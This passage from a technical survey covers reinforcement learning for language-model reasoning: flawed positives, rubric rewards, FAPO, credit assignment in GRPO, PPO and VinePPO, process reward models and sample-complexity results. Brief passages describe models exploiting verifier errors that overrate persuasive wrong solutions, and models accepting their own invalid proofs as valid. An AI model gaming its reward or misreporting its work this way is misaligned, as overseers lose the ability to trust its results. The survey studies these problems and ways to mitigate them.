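- Blind guessing can't explain the result. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4 per cent of the time.
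- If the model were estimating answers from clues in the question, it should do worse on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions. It did about as well there.

This leaves out the possibility that the model does part of the calculation internally. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which could come from a nearly correct calculation. But the four collections are older than the model, so the answers could also have been in its training data. Problems published after its training would be a better test. Mang and colleagues describe the link to memorisation as a correlation.

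Reasoning that follows an early answer tends to be worse, whatever the source of that answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut chains of thought at regular intervals and asked the model for its answer at each point. They counted a solution as prematurely confident if the early answers already agreed with the final one. On commonsense questions that the models answered correctly, 12.5 per cent of the prematurely confident solutions contained a flaw, compared with 3.7 per cent of those in which confidence grew gradually. The link was weaker on other tasks. On graduate-level science questions, prematurely confident solutions averaged 2.78 flaws and the others 2.50.

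Larger models had the same problem in 2025. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning also led to 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These models are now several generations old, and the researchers chose the questions to provoke the fault, so the shares don't show how often current models do this.

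### Rubric rewards

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the six kinds of fault, and a smaller model learned to score solutions against the rubric.

They measured the effect with *Verified Pass@N*, the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. If a single attempt at a problem achieves this with probability $v$, then

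$$\text{Verified Pass@}N = 1 - (1-v)^N,$$

and the reported score is the average over problems. With $N = 1{,}024$, a value of $v$ as low as 0.1 per cent gives a 64 per cent chance of success. The metric therefore shows whether a model can ever produce a sound solution, which is very different from whether it usually does.

On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7 per cent with outcome rewards and 62.6 per cent with rubric rewards. The published figures imply that ordinary Pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, also rose, from 57.9 to 83.9 per cent. So the model trained with rubric rewards found more correct answers as well as better arguments for them. Across the tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this increase to longer, more detailed solutions, in which small slips are more likely.

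Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which solutions were sound. Its judgments matched those of human experts well and didn't favor the model trained on rubrics. However, one accepted solution in 1,024 is enough to count as a success, so even rare misjudgments can inflate the score. The researchers also couldn't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from a much stronger model.

### What happens to flawed positives during training?

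In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for flawed positives, meaning correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, in reinforcement learning rollouts. They tested three models from the Qwen and Llama families, and a Qwen3 model judged 20 to 40 per cent of the rollouts with correct answers to be flawed. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at about 30 per cent.

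Ding and colleagues then tried giving flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but performed better in the end. They conclude that rewarding flawed positives helps early in training, when a model can rarely produce a fully correct solution, but holds it back later by reinforcing unreliable reasoning.

FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization) is designed to keep the early benefit. A sound solution with a correct answer earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so the 0 can count for or against a solution:

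| Eight attempts at one problem | Average reward | Flawed positive compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 above |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 below |

Training therefore encourages flawed positives while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and automatically starts to discourage flawed positives once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

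Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the flaws. It did this slightly better than the much larger model that had labelled its training data, and running it added less than 20 per cent to the training time. The table compares FAPO with ordinary outcome rewards for a 32-billion-parameter model, in percentages.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
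|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 | 15.5 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 51.0 | 53.1 | 45.7 | 42.0 |

GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, which makes it easier to reach the right answer with bad reasoning. Human reviewers checked 20 correct answers per model and test and found the same pattern, although the samples are too small to give reliable rates.

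One result casts doubt on how much flawed positives help. Ding and colleagues also varied when training began to penalize the 7-billion-parameter model's flawed positives. Accuracy was 32.1 per cent with no penalty and 36.8 per cent with the standard setting. It was highest, at 39.6 per cent, when the penalty began earlier, once there was one sound solution for every two wrong answers. The early period in which flawed positives are useful may therefore be short.

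### Do outcome rewards improve reasoning or damage it?

Many researchers think that outcome rewards leave the reasoning largely unsupervised. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Gao and Ke, 2025) argues that this lets models produce plausible but incorrect steps. The opposing view is that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often, so rewarding correct answers indirectly favours it.

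Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the opposing view into a theorem. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning gives a correct answer and $\beta$ the probability that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta.$$

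Sound attempts earn $\alpha$ on average and unsound ones $\beta$, so their distances from the overall average are

$$\alpha - \mu = (1-p)(\alpha-\beta), \qquad \beta - \mu = -p(\alpha-\beta).$$

If $\alpha > \beta$ and GRPO samples enough attempts, sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning has a negative one, even though the grader checks only the answer.

Suppose $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The average reward is 0.54. Sound attempts earn 0.36 more than this on average, and unsound attempts earn 0.24 less. But each flawed positive, an unsound attempt that reaches the correct answer, earns 1, which is 0.46 above the average. The update therefore discourages unsound reasoning overall but encourages the unsound solutions that reach the correct answer.

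The long-run result depends on $\beta$. In this example, two thirds of the correct answers rest on sound reasoning. If $p$ rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, that share rises to 92 per cent. But if the model also learns which shortcuts succeed, $p$ might rise to 0.6 and $\beta$ to 0.675. Accuracy would then rise from 54 to 81 per cent, but a third of the correct answers would still rest on flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but they acknowledge that outcome rewards can reinforce biases that happen to give correct answers.

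Their measurements support a slow improvement. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and had a smaller model judge its reasoning several times. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues used the same collection of training problems and saw no improvement in the share, but they trained a smaller model and used a different judge. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

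Two studies of an even smaller Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, also disagree. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found fewer errors in the model's correctly answered school problems after training on outcome rewards, but their automatic judge matched human labels only 57.8 per cent of the time. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found that the share of valid solutions fell from 56 to 40 per cent, but they graded only 45 questions, so chance could account for much of the drop.

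Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people check the reasoning behind models' correct answers to school math problems. With reinforcement learning on final answers alone, at least 12.4 per cent of these solutions contained an error, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best method that used feedback on steps. But when a model had first learned from human-written solutions, reinforcement learning on final answers hardly changed the error rate, which went from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent. All these figures are uncertain because the human checkers often disagreed.

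Programs allow a stricter check, because an interpreter can supply the true value of each variable. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) reports that a model trained only on final results predicted 85.6 per cent of final results correctly, but only 63.5 per cent of intermediate values. Rewards for intermediate values raised these figures to 91.6 and 80.7 per cent. This is good evidence that many steps are still wrong after training with outcome rewards, but without a measurement from before training, it can't show that the rewards cause the errors.

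Sometimes a model improves without using its reasoning much. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and tested whether cutting its reasoning short changed its answer. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell in 19 of the 40. Where that influence ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first. The influence rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

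In experiments with an arithmetic puzzle, Gai and colleagues found that hard problems made a model less likely to reason properly. On hard versions, the untrained model rarely wrote reasoning that built gradually towards an answer, so the reward had little of it to reinforce. When they added a penalty for early confidence, accuracy rose by 42 points and flawed reasoning fell by 48 points. Outcome rewards therefore seem most likely to improve reasoning when the model already produces some sound solutions and has no easier way to get the answer.

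Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so they need a different reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then accept them as valid. They trained a verifier to give each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and used its score as the main part of the reward. A verifier could give the right score while inventing faults, so they trained another model to check that the reported faults were real. The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade its own work, and it received a higher reward for admitting a fault than for falsely claiming the proof was correct. With many attempts and rounds of revision, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

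## How does training decide which step to credit or blame?

Suppose a model working on the coat problem wrongly writes that the new price is 90 dollars, calculates correctly from there and answers 12.50. An outcome reward gives the whole text a 0, but training changes the probabilities of individual tokens, so it needs a rule for dividing the blame among them, and finding such a rule is called the credit assignment problem.

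One rule is to credit or blame each step according to its advantage, which for text is the change in value. Suppose the value starts at 0.6. It drops to 0.1 after the false price, because the model fixes that mistake only one time in ten, and stays at 0.1 during the correct arithmetic that follows.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Change in value | Whole-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
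| The new price is 90 dollars. | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 25 per cent of 90 dollars is 22.50 dollars. | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| So the coat now costs 67.50 dollars. | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| That is 12.50 dollars less. Answer: 12.50. | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The false price gets most of the blame. The last step is locally correct but gets a little blame, because submitting the answer removes the last chance to correct the error. A method that scores only the whole answer subtracts the starting value of 0.6 from the reward of 0 and gives every step −0.6, including the correct multiplication.

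The changes in value also add up to −0.6. This holds for any solution, because the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right] = r(s_T) - V(s_0).$$

Here $V(s_T)$ is the reward of the finished text. Either kind of score can serve as $A_t$ in the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights $\theta$:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

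The gradient of the token's log-probability points towards weights that make the token more probable. Training moves the weights in that direction when $A_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

### One score for the whole answer

The penalty for a correct multiplication mostly averages out over many attempts. Suppose that after the false price, the model can either continue with "25 per cent of 90 dollars is 22.50 dollars", which has a value of 0.1, or write "No, the price is 100 dollars", which has a value of 0.9. Their whole-answer scores average 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. These differ by 0.8, just as the values do. Subtracting the same number from every alternative doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of the alternatives must still add up to 1. But the scores are noisy, because each sentence's score also depends on how every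 other sentence in the answer happened to turn out.

GRPO estimates the starting value from a group of $G$ answers to the same problem. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the answer gets the same $\hat A_i$. If five of eight attempts at the coat problem succeed, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each correct answer gets 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.

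If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal at all. For a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, this happens in $0.95^8$, or 66 per cent, of groups. (It was for such groups that Gan and colleagues brought in their step scores.)

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, point out that the group mean estimates only the value of the question and becomes biased once the answer has begun. After "The new price is 90 dollars", the fair baseline is 0.1 rather than 0.6.

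DeepSeek continued to use GRPO in building DeepSeek-V4. Chen and colleagues note that GRPO's successors DAPO, GSPO and CISPO improve other parts of the algorithm, such as the limits on each update, but still compare every token with the group mean.

A method can beat GRPO without locating any mistakes. GRPO-λ multiplies each token's score by a weight that depends on its position. In the basic version, the weight of token $j$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is

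$$w_j = \sum_{l=0}^{T-j} (\gamma\lambda)^l,$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, the weight is nearly 100 far from the end and 1 at the last token. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by more than 3 points over GRPO. Other patterns of weights helped too. But a rule based on position would treat a true price of 100 dollars and a false price of 90 dollars alike, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that a method blames the right step.

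### PPO and its value network

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, tries to estimate the value at every token. It trains a second model, the value network or critic, alongside the policy. The critic reads a prefix and outputs an estimate $\hat V(s_t)$. In the simplest form, training minimises the squared error

$$\left(\hat V(s_t) - r(s_T)\right)^2,$$

averaged over all the prefixes in a batch of answers. Every prefix of the failed coat solution has the same target, 0. If the prefix about 90 dollars occurred in a thousand solutions and a hundred of them succeeded, the best prediction would be 0.1. But prefixes hardly ever recur, so the critic has to generalise from other texts.

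PPO turns the estimates into advantages by first calculating the change at each token, $\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, with the estimate after the end of the answer set to 0. It then combines these changes:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 0$ and perfect estimates, this gives the changes in the table: −0.5, 0, 0 and −0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave $r(s_T) - \hat V(s_t)$, which gives −0.6, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Using $\lambda = 1$ is noisier but relies less on the critic. Chen and colleagues note that PPO worked better with $\lambda = 1$ than with 0.95 in the experiments for DeepSeek-R1.

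Finally, PPO limits each update. If $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right).$$

The clip function keeps $\rho_t$ within $\epsilon$ of 1. Once a token's probability has moved that far in the favoured direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. GRPO uses the same limit but removes the critic.

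All of this depends on how accurate $\hat V$ is. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) compared a critic's estimates with averages over 256 rollouts, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. At best, the critic's estimate was within 0.05 of the rollout average 65 per cent of the time. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance (one in five).

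The critic had seemed accurate by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in its targets. These results are compatible if the critic mainly learns which problems are easy. A problem's difficulty predicts much of the reward but doesn't help to choose between two steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew as the reasoning went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorised patterns, whereas later steps vary more.

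Chen and colleagues found that critics collapse towards the group average on their benchmark of intermediate states. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained a critic on its solutions. On new data, the critic's average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for GRPO's group mean. Noise in the benchmark's reference values alone contributes about 0.09 to the error when the value is near 0.5. So PPO can use a large second model and still get roughly the same baseline as GRPO.

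### VinePPO

VinePPO replaces the critic with rollouts. It takes each intermediate prefix of a training solution, has the current policy continue from it $K$ times and averages the rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r^{(k)}, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

At the final step, the actual reward replaces $\hat V(s_{t+1})$. To save computation, the method calculates one advantage for each reasoning step and gives it to all the tokens in that step. It uses the extra rollouts only to estimate values, not to update the policy.

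The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and Kazemnejad and colleagues used $K = 9$ rollouts per prefix. With nine rollouts, the estimated drop of 0.5 for the false coat price would have a standard error of about 0.19, so this estimate would usually reveal the mistake but often miss a step that lowers the value by 0.1.

VinePPO was more accurate than the other methods tested, including PPO and GRPO, on both school and competition mathematics. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one. The two methods shared all settings except how they estimated values, which is good evidence that better value estimates improve training. VinePPO also did better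 on the test problems at the same accuracy on the training problems.

The computation required is a serious obstacle for long reasoning. For a solution with 100 equally long steps, generating nine continuations from each step would produce about as much text as 450 complete solutions, since the average continuation is half as long as a complete solution. Chen and colleagues consider rollouts at this scale impractical for large training runs.

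### Repairing the value estimates

Two projects from 2026 try to get better value estimates without extra rollouts. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) first tests whether PPO's critic can predict if the value rises or falls between two points in a solution. The critic predicted the right direction 50.3 per cent of the time early in training and 45.9 per cent at the end. In one solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the success rate of rollouts by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

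TPPO changes what the critic has to output. Suppose the policy is fixed and the reward is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, adding the token or step $a_t$ changes the log-odds of success by

$$\ln\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \ln\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \ln\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

When the value of the coat solution falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the odds of success fall from 1.5 to 1/9, a factor of 13.5. The sentence about 90 dollars must therefore be 13.5 times as probable in attempts that go on to fail as in those that succeed. The logarithms of these factors add up along the solution, so TPPO's critic outputs one number at each position, sums the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. The critic is still trained only on the final outcome.

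Models trained with TPPO scored on average 7.0 points higher than those trained with PPO at 4 billion parameters, and 8.4 points higher at 8 billion. With the policy held fixed, however, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7 per cent of the time, or 53.9 per cent where the rollouts gave a clearer signal. A standard critic with the same loss scored 50.7 and 51.1 per cent. Such a small improvement in predicting direction probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantages depend on the level of each of the critic's estimates, so more accurate levels could help even when the critic still can't identify the faulty step.

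Chen and colleagues instead pool information from answers that GRPO has already sampled. Their first method, Numca, represents a partial solution by the numbers it contains. "After the rise the coat costs 100 dollars" and "The price goes up to 100 dollars" are worded differently but share the number 100, so Numca groups them and averages the rewards of all the answers in the group. This reduced the average error to 0.136, from 0.164 for GRPO's group mean. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Numca instead of GRPO raised its scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points on five mathematics benchmarks and lowered its AIME score by 0.9 points.

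The grouping is crude because a solution that also writes out the intermediate 20 dollars is put in a different group, while two solutions that use the same numbers differently can be put in the same one. On science questions, where numbers are scarcer, Numca's error was 0.217, no better than the group mean's 0.215.

The second method, Hista, compares the model's internal activity instead of its numbers. It estimates the value of a state by averaging the rewards of other answers, giving more weight to those with similar internal states. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this estimate is more accurate than the group mean, and Hista beat their other methods in every subject they tested. Like Numca, it treats different texts as nearly the same state.

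### Step labels from people

A process reward model can assign credit to individual steps if it is trained on good labels. In the best-known early example, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), people marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. To avoid wasting effort on obvious mistakes, they mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly.

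Annotators stopped at the first incorrect step, which made step labels simple to compare with outcome labels. For a sound solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. The model learned to predict the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities.

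Picking the solution that the process reward model scored highest out of many solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, more than majority voting or picking with a reward model trained on outcomes. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled comparison, with their large process reward model in place of the human annotators. Training on step labels still gave better results, even when the large model also judged whole solutions, which removed many of the false positives from the outcome labels.

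These experiments tested ways of choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so the results don't show how much step labels help as a training reward. Uesato and colleagues had compared the two kinds of feedback on easier school mathematics in 2022 and found similar accuracy on final answers.

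### Step labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so many later researchers generate them automatically. They continue from the end of each step several times and use the share of correct answers as the step's label. But this share estimates the value, which can differ from correctness in both directions:

| Step in the coat problem | True? | Model that continues | Successful rollouts | Label |
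|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new price is 90 dollars. | No | Usually rechecks its figures | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| The final price is 80 × (1 − 1/16) dollars. | Yes | Often slips with fractions | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |

These counts are illustrative. The first step is false, but the model usually corrects it. The second step correctly combines the rise and the fall into one expression, $(1 + 1/4)(1 - 1/4) = 1 - 1/16$, which leads directly to 75 dollars. But if the model can't finish the calculation, the second step still looks like a mistake.

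Training on rollout labels hurts performance on tests such as *ProcessBench*, where Math-Shepherd, which learned from rollouts, did badly. But the value these labels estimate, the chance of success from a given step, is the right quantity for credit assignment, because the policy gradient uses changes in that chance. The labels do go out of date as training changes the policy, because they describe the model that produced the rollouts.

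### Turning step scores into rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding a model for reaching valuable states can teach it the wrong policy, even if we have an accurate value for every step. Rewarding changes in value avoids this problem.

If training adds up the values after each step, it can favour a safe method over one that can earn more. In a two-step task, suppose the safe method always earns 0.8 points, while an ambitious method earns 1 point if the second step is right and nothing otherwise. The current policy gets that step right 30 per cent of the time, so the value after the first step is 0.8 for the safe method and 0.3 for the ambitious one. Over both steps, the safe method's values total 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while the ambitious method's total only 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 even when it is executed perfectly.

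If training instead rewards the changes in value, and the starting value is 0.55, the safe method earns 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. The ambitious one, done correctly, earns −0.25 + 0.7 = 0.45. The gap of 0.2 is the same as the gap in actual points because the intermediate values cancel, as in the failed coat solution. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the advantages of any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, which supports rewarding progress instead of correctness, as *Rewarding Progress* does.

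In free-form text, if each step's reward is its value, the model can collect more reward by writing more steps. At a value of 0.9, each true but irrelevant remark would add another 0.9. Rewarding the change in value instead would give such remarks roughly nothing.

Rewards for correct steps can also add up to the wrong total. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99 per cent of the time. If each correct step earns a point, the expected score is 99 out of 100, although most solutions contain a mistake.

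A learned scorer is never perfectly accurate, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer overrates. The guarantee of Jia and colleagues reflects this: it requires small errors on the texts that any new policy might write, not just on those in the scorer's training data. One precaution is to keep the outcome in the reward. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, use

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{process}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{outcome}}.$$

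One method trains the process reward model to give consistent scores to neighbouring steps by using the model's own estimate from a few steps later as part of the target. With the combined reward, training on 2,500 problems matched the results other methods got with 50,100.

The mixture limits exploitation only if $\alpha$ is small enough. Suppose a persuasive wrong solution gets a process score of 0.9 and a clumsy correct one gets 0.5. The wrong solution gets the higher reward if $0.9\alpha > 0.5\alpha + (1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha$ above about 0.71. Verifiers often accept faulty steps, as the tests on difficult proofs showed, so a model trained to raise its score has many such errors to exploit.

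### Is learning from outcomes harder?

If step labels carry so much more information, one might expect training on outcomes to need vastly more data. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues points the other way. They start with a fixed collection of $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each, and assume that the outcome is the sum of unknown rewards for the individual steps. The learner sees only the totals. It fits a reward function $\hat r$ for single steps by making its predicted totals match the observed ones as closely as possible. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

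$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected reward under the fitted reward function $\hat r$. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under $\pi$ to how often it occurs in the data. Learning from step rewards depends on the same kind of coverage, so using outcome labels instead increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in $H$.

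The fitted rewards could be wrong at individual steps even when their totals match, because a reward that is 0.3 too high at one step cancels one that is 0.3 too low at another. The proof limits such cancellations using the Markov property, which means that once a solution reaches a given state, its future no longer depends on how it got there. If the errors before and after that state both varied widely, they could not cancel for every combination of paths into and out of it, and some totals would be noticeably wrong.

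Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined more exactly how much extra data is needed to train on outcomes alone. When coverage is good and each outcome is the sum of its step rewards, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ solutions. This is a factor of $H$ more than with step rewards, and no algorithm can avoid the increase.

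They also proved that if the outcome is a success only when every step succeeds, the learner may need on the order of $2^H$ solutions, even with good coverage. For example, a combination lock with 20 switches, each either up or down, opens about once in a million random attempts. If a label showed whether each switch was right, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

We can also make the lock's outcome a sum by defining the state as all the switches set so far and giving a single reward of 1 after the last switch if the combination is right. The theorem of Jia and colleagues then applies, but the difficulty is now in the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ instead of the reward. $C(\pi)$ is about a million because the data contains the correct full combination only once in $2^{20}$ attempts.

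Reasoning text has the same problem. The state contains everything written so far, so covering the final state means covering the entire solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as an action. Their theorem is correct, but it therefore gives little reassurance about long reasoning unless different texts can count as the same state. It also applies to a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new solutions with the current policy.

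Emadi places reasoning outside the theorem's favourable case for this reason, and derives a different limit. Suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step, measured by the chi-squared divergence. If that difference starts at $\Delta^2$, then telling the two apart from final outcomes, $h$ steps later, takes at least on the order of

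$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{h}\Delta^2}$$

samples. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a million outcomes suffice to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32 steps. Emadi concludes that critics may collapse because the outcomes contain too little information about early steps.

If a false step cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1, a few dozen rollouts from before and after it will reveal the drop. In the TPPO example, rollouts showed a drop of 0.992 that the critic missed. The signal fades when later steps erase the difference, for instance because the model usually repairs the mistake. The mistake then has little effect on the reward, so a model can ignore it and still answer well. The mistake matters much more if we want the written reasoning to be correct.

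Other work from 2026 also finds large savings from intermediate supervision, in different settings. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when a learner sees complete worked solutions, the number of examples it needs can be independent of the solutions' length. This result applies to imitating correct text, not to learning from rewards, and it requires a limit on the complexity of the next-token rules the learner considers. Guo's doctoral thesis (2026) derives, in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a saving proportional to $n/\log n$ for chains of $n$ steps. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that would be a factor of 6.7 at 20 steps, far smaller than the exponential gap for a lock.

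Labels on every step may not be necessary. In Emadi's model, the signal starts fading anew at each checked step, so the step furthest from its next check is the hardest to judge. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced checks work best. But the number of checks must still grow almost in proportion to the length of the reasoning to keep the amount of data manageable.

Sometimes a model can learn to judge steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that reads a piece of reasoning, thinks about it and predicts the outcome. If the model predicts well, the outcome isn't obvious from the input, and the steps largely determine the outcome, then the model's thoughts must contain information about which steps are correct. Flawed positives, which reach the right answer through faulty steps, weaken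 the last condition. Where they are common, as on olympiad problems, a model could predict many outcomes correctly without learning to recognise the faulty steps.

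## Does a smaller or checked state reduce errors?

Nearly every prefix is new, so there are rarely two results from the same state to compare. A shorter state would recur more often and drop old mistakes, but it would also lose any useful information that wasn't copied into it. Another remedy is to check each intermediate result before keeping it.

### A board instead of a list of moves

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that the growing prefix limits what reinforcement learning can teach. They replace it with a compact description of the current situation, which they call a Markov state. (The full prefix has the Markov property too, but it isn't compact.)

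Their simplest test is a combination lock with ten positions in a row and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained two small neural networks on this task with the same algorithm. The network given the agent's current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while the one given only the agent's previous actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

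The position takes only ten values, but there are 1,023 possible lists of fewer than ten actions, and the lists get longer after a reset. Unlike a list of actions, the position also shows whether the last action was right, because a wrong one puts the agent back at the start.

Yuan and Xie then trained Qwen3-4B on three puzzles. In Sudoku and Futoshiki the player fills a grid with numbers under certain constraints, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model chose one move at a time and earned a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. One version saw the starting board and all its moves so far, and another saw only the current board. A third saw every board and every move. These are the percentages of attempts that solved the puzzle:

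| Puzzle | Starting board and moves | Current board only | All boards and moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3 | 97.1 | 91.1 |
| Sokoban | 2.5 | 76.1 | 57.4 |
| Futoshiki | 0.2 | 75.0 | 44.4 |

(The last column comes from a fuller set of results, in which the scores for the moves-only version differ by up to 1.2 points.)

On Sokoban and Futoshiki, most of the improvement came from showing the model the current board. Removing the history added another 19 to 31 points, although the history contained nothing false. On puzzles harder than those in training, the version shown only the current board succeeded in 31.6 per cent of Sokoban attempts and 42.6 per cent of Futoshiki attempts, while the version shown only the moves solved none.

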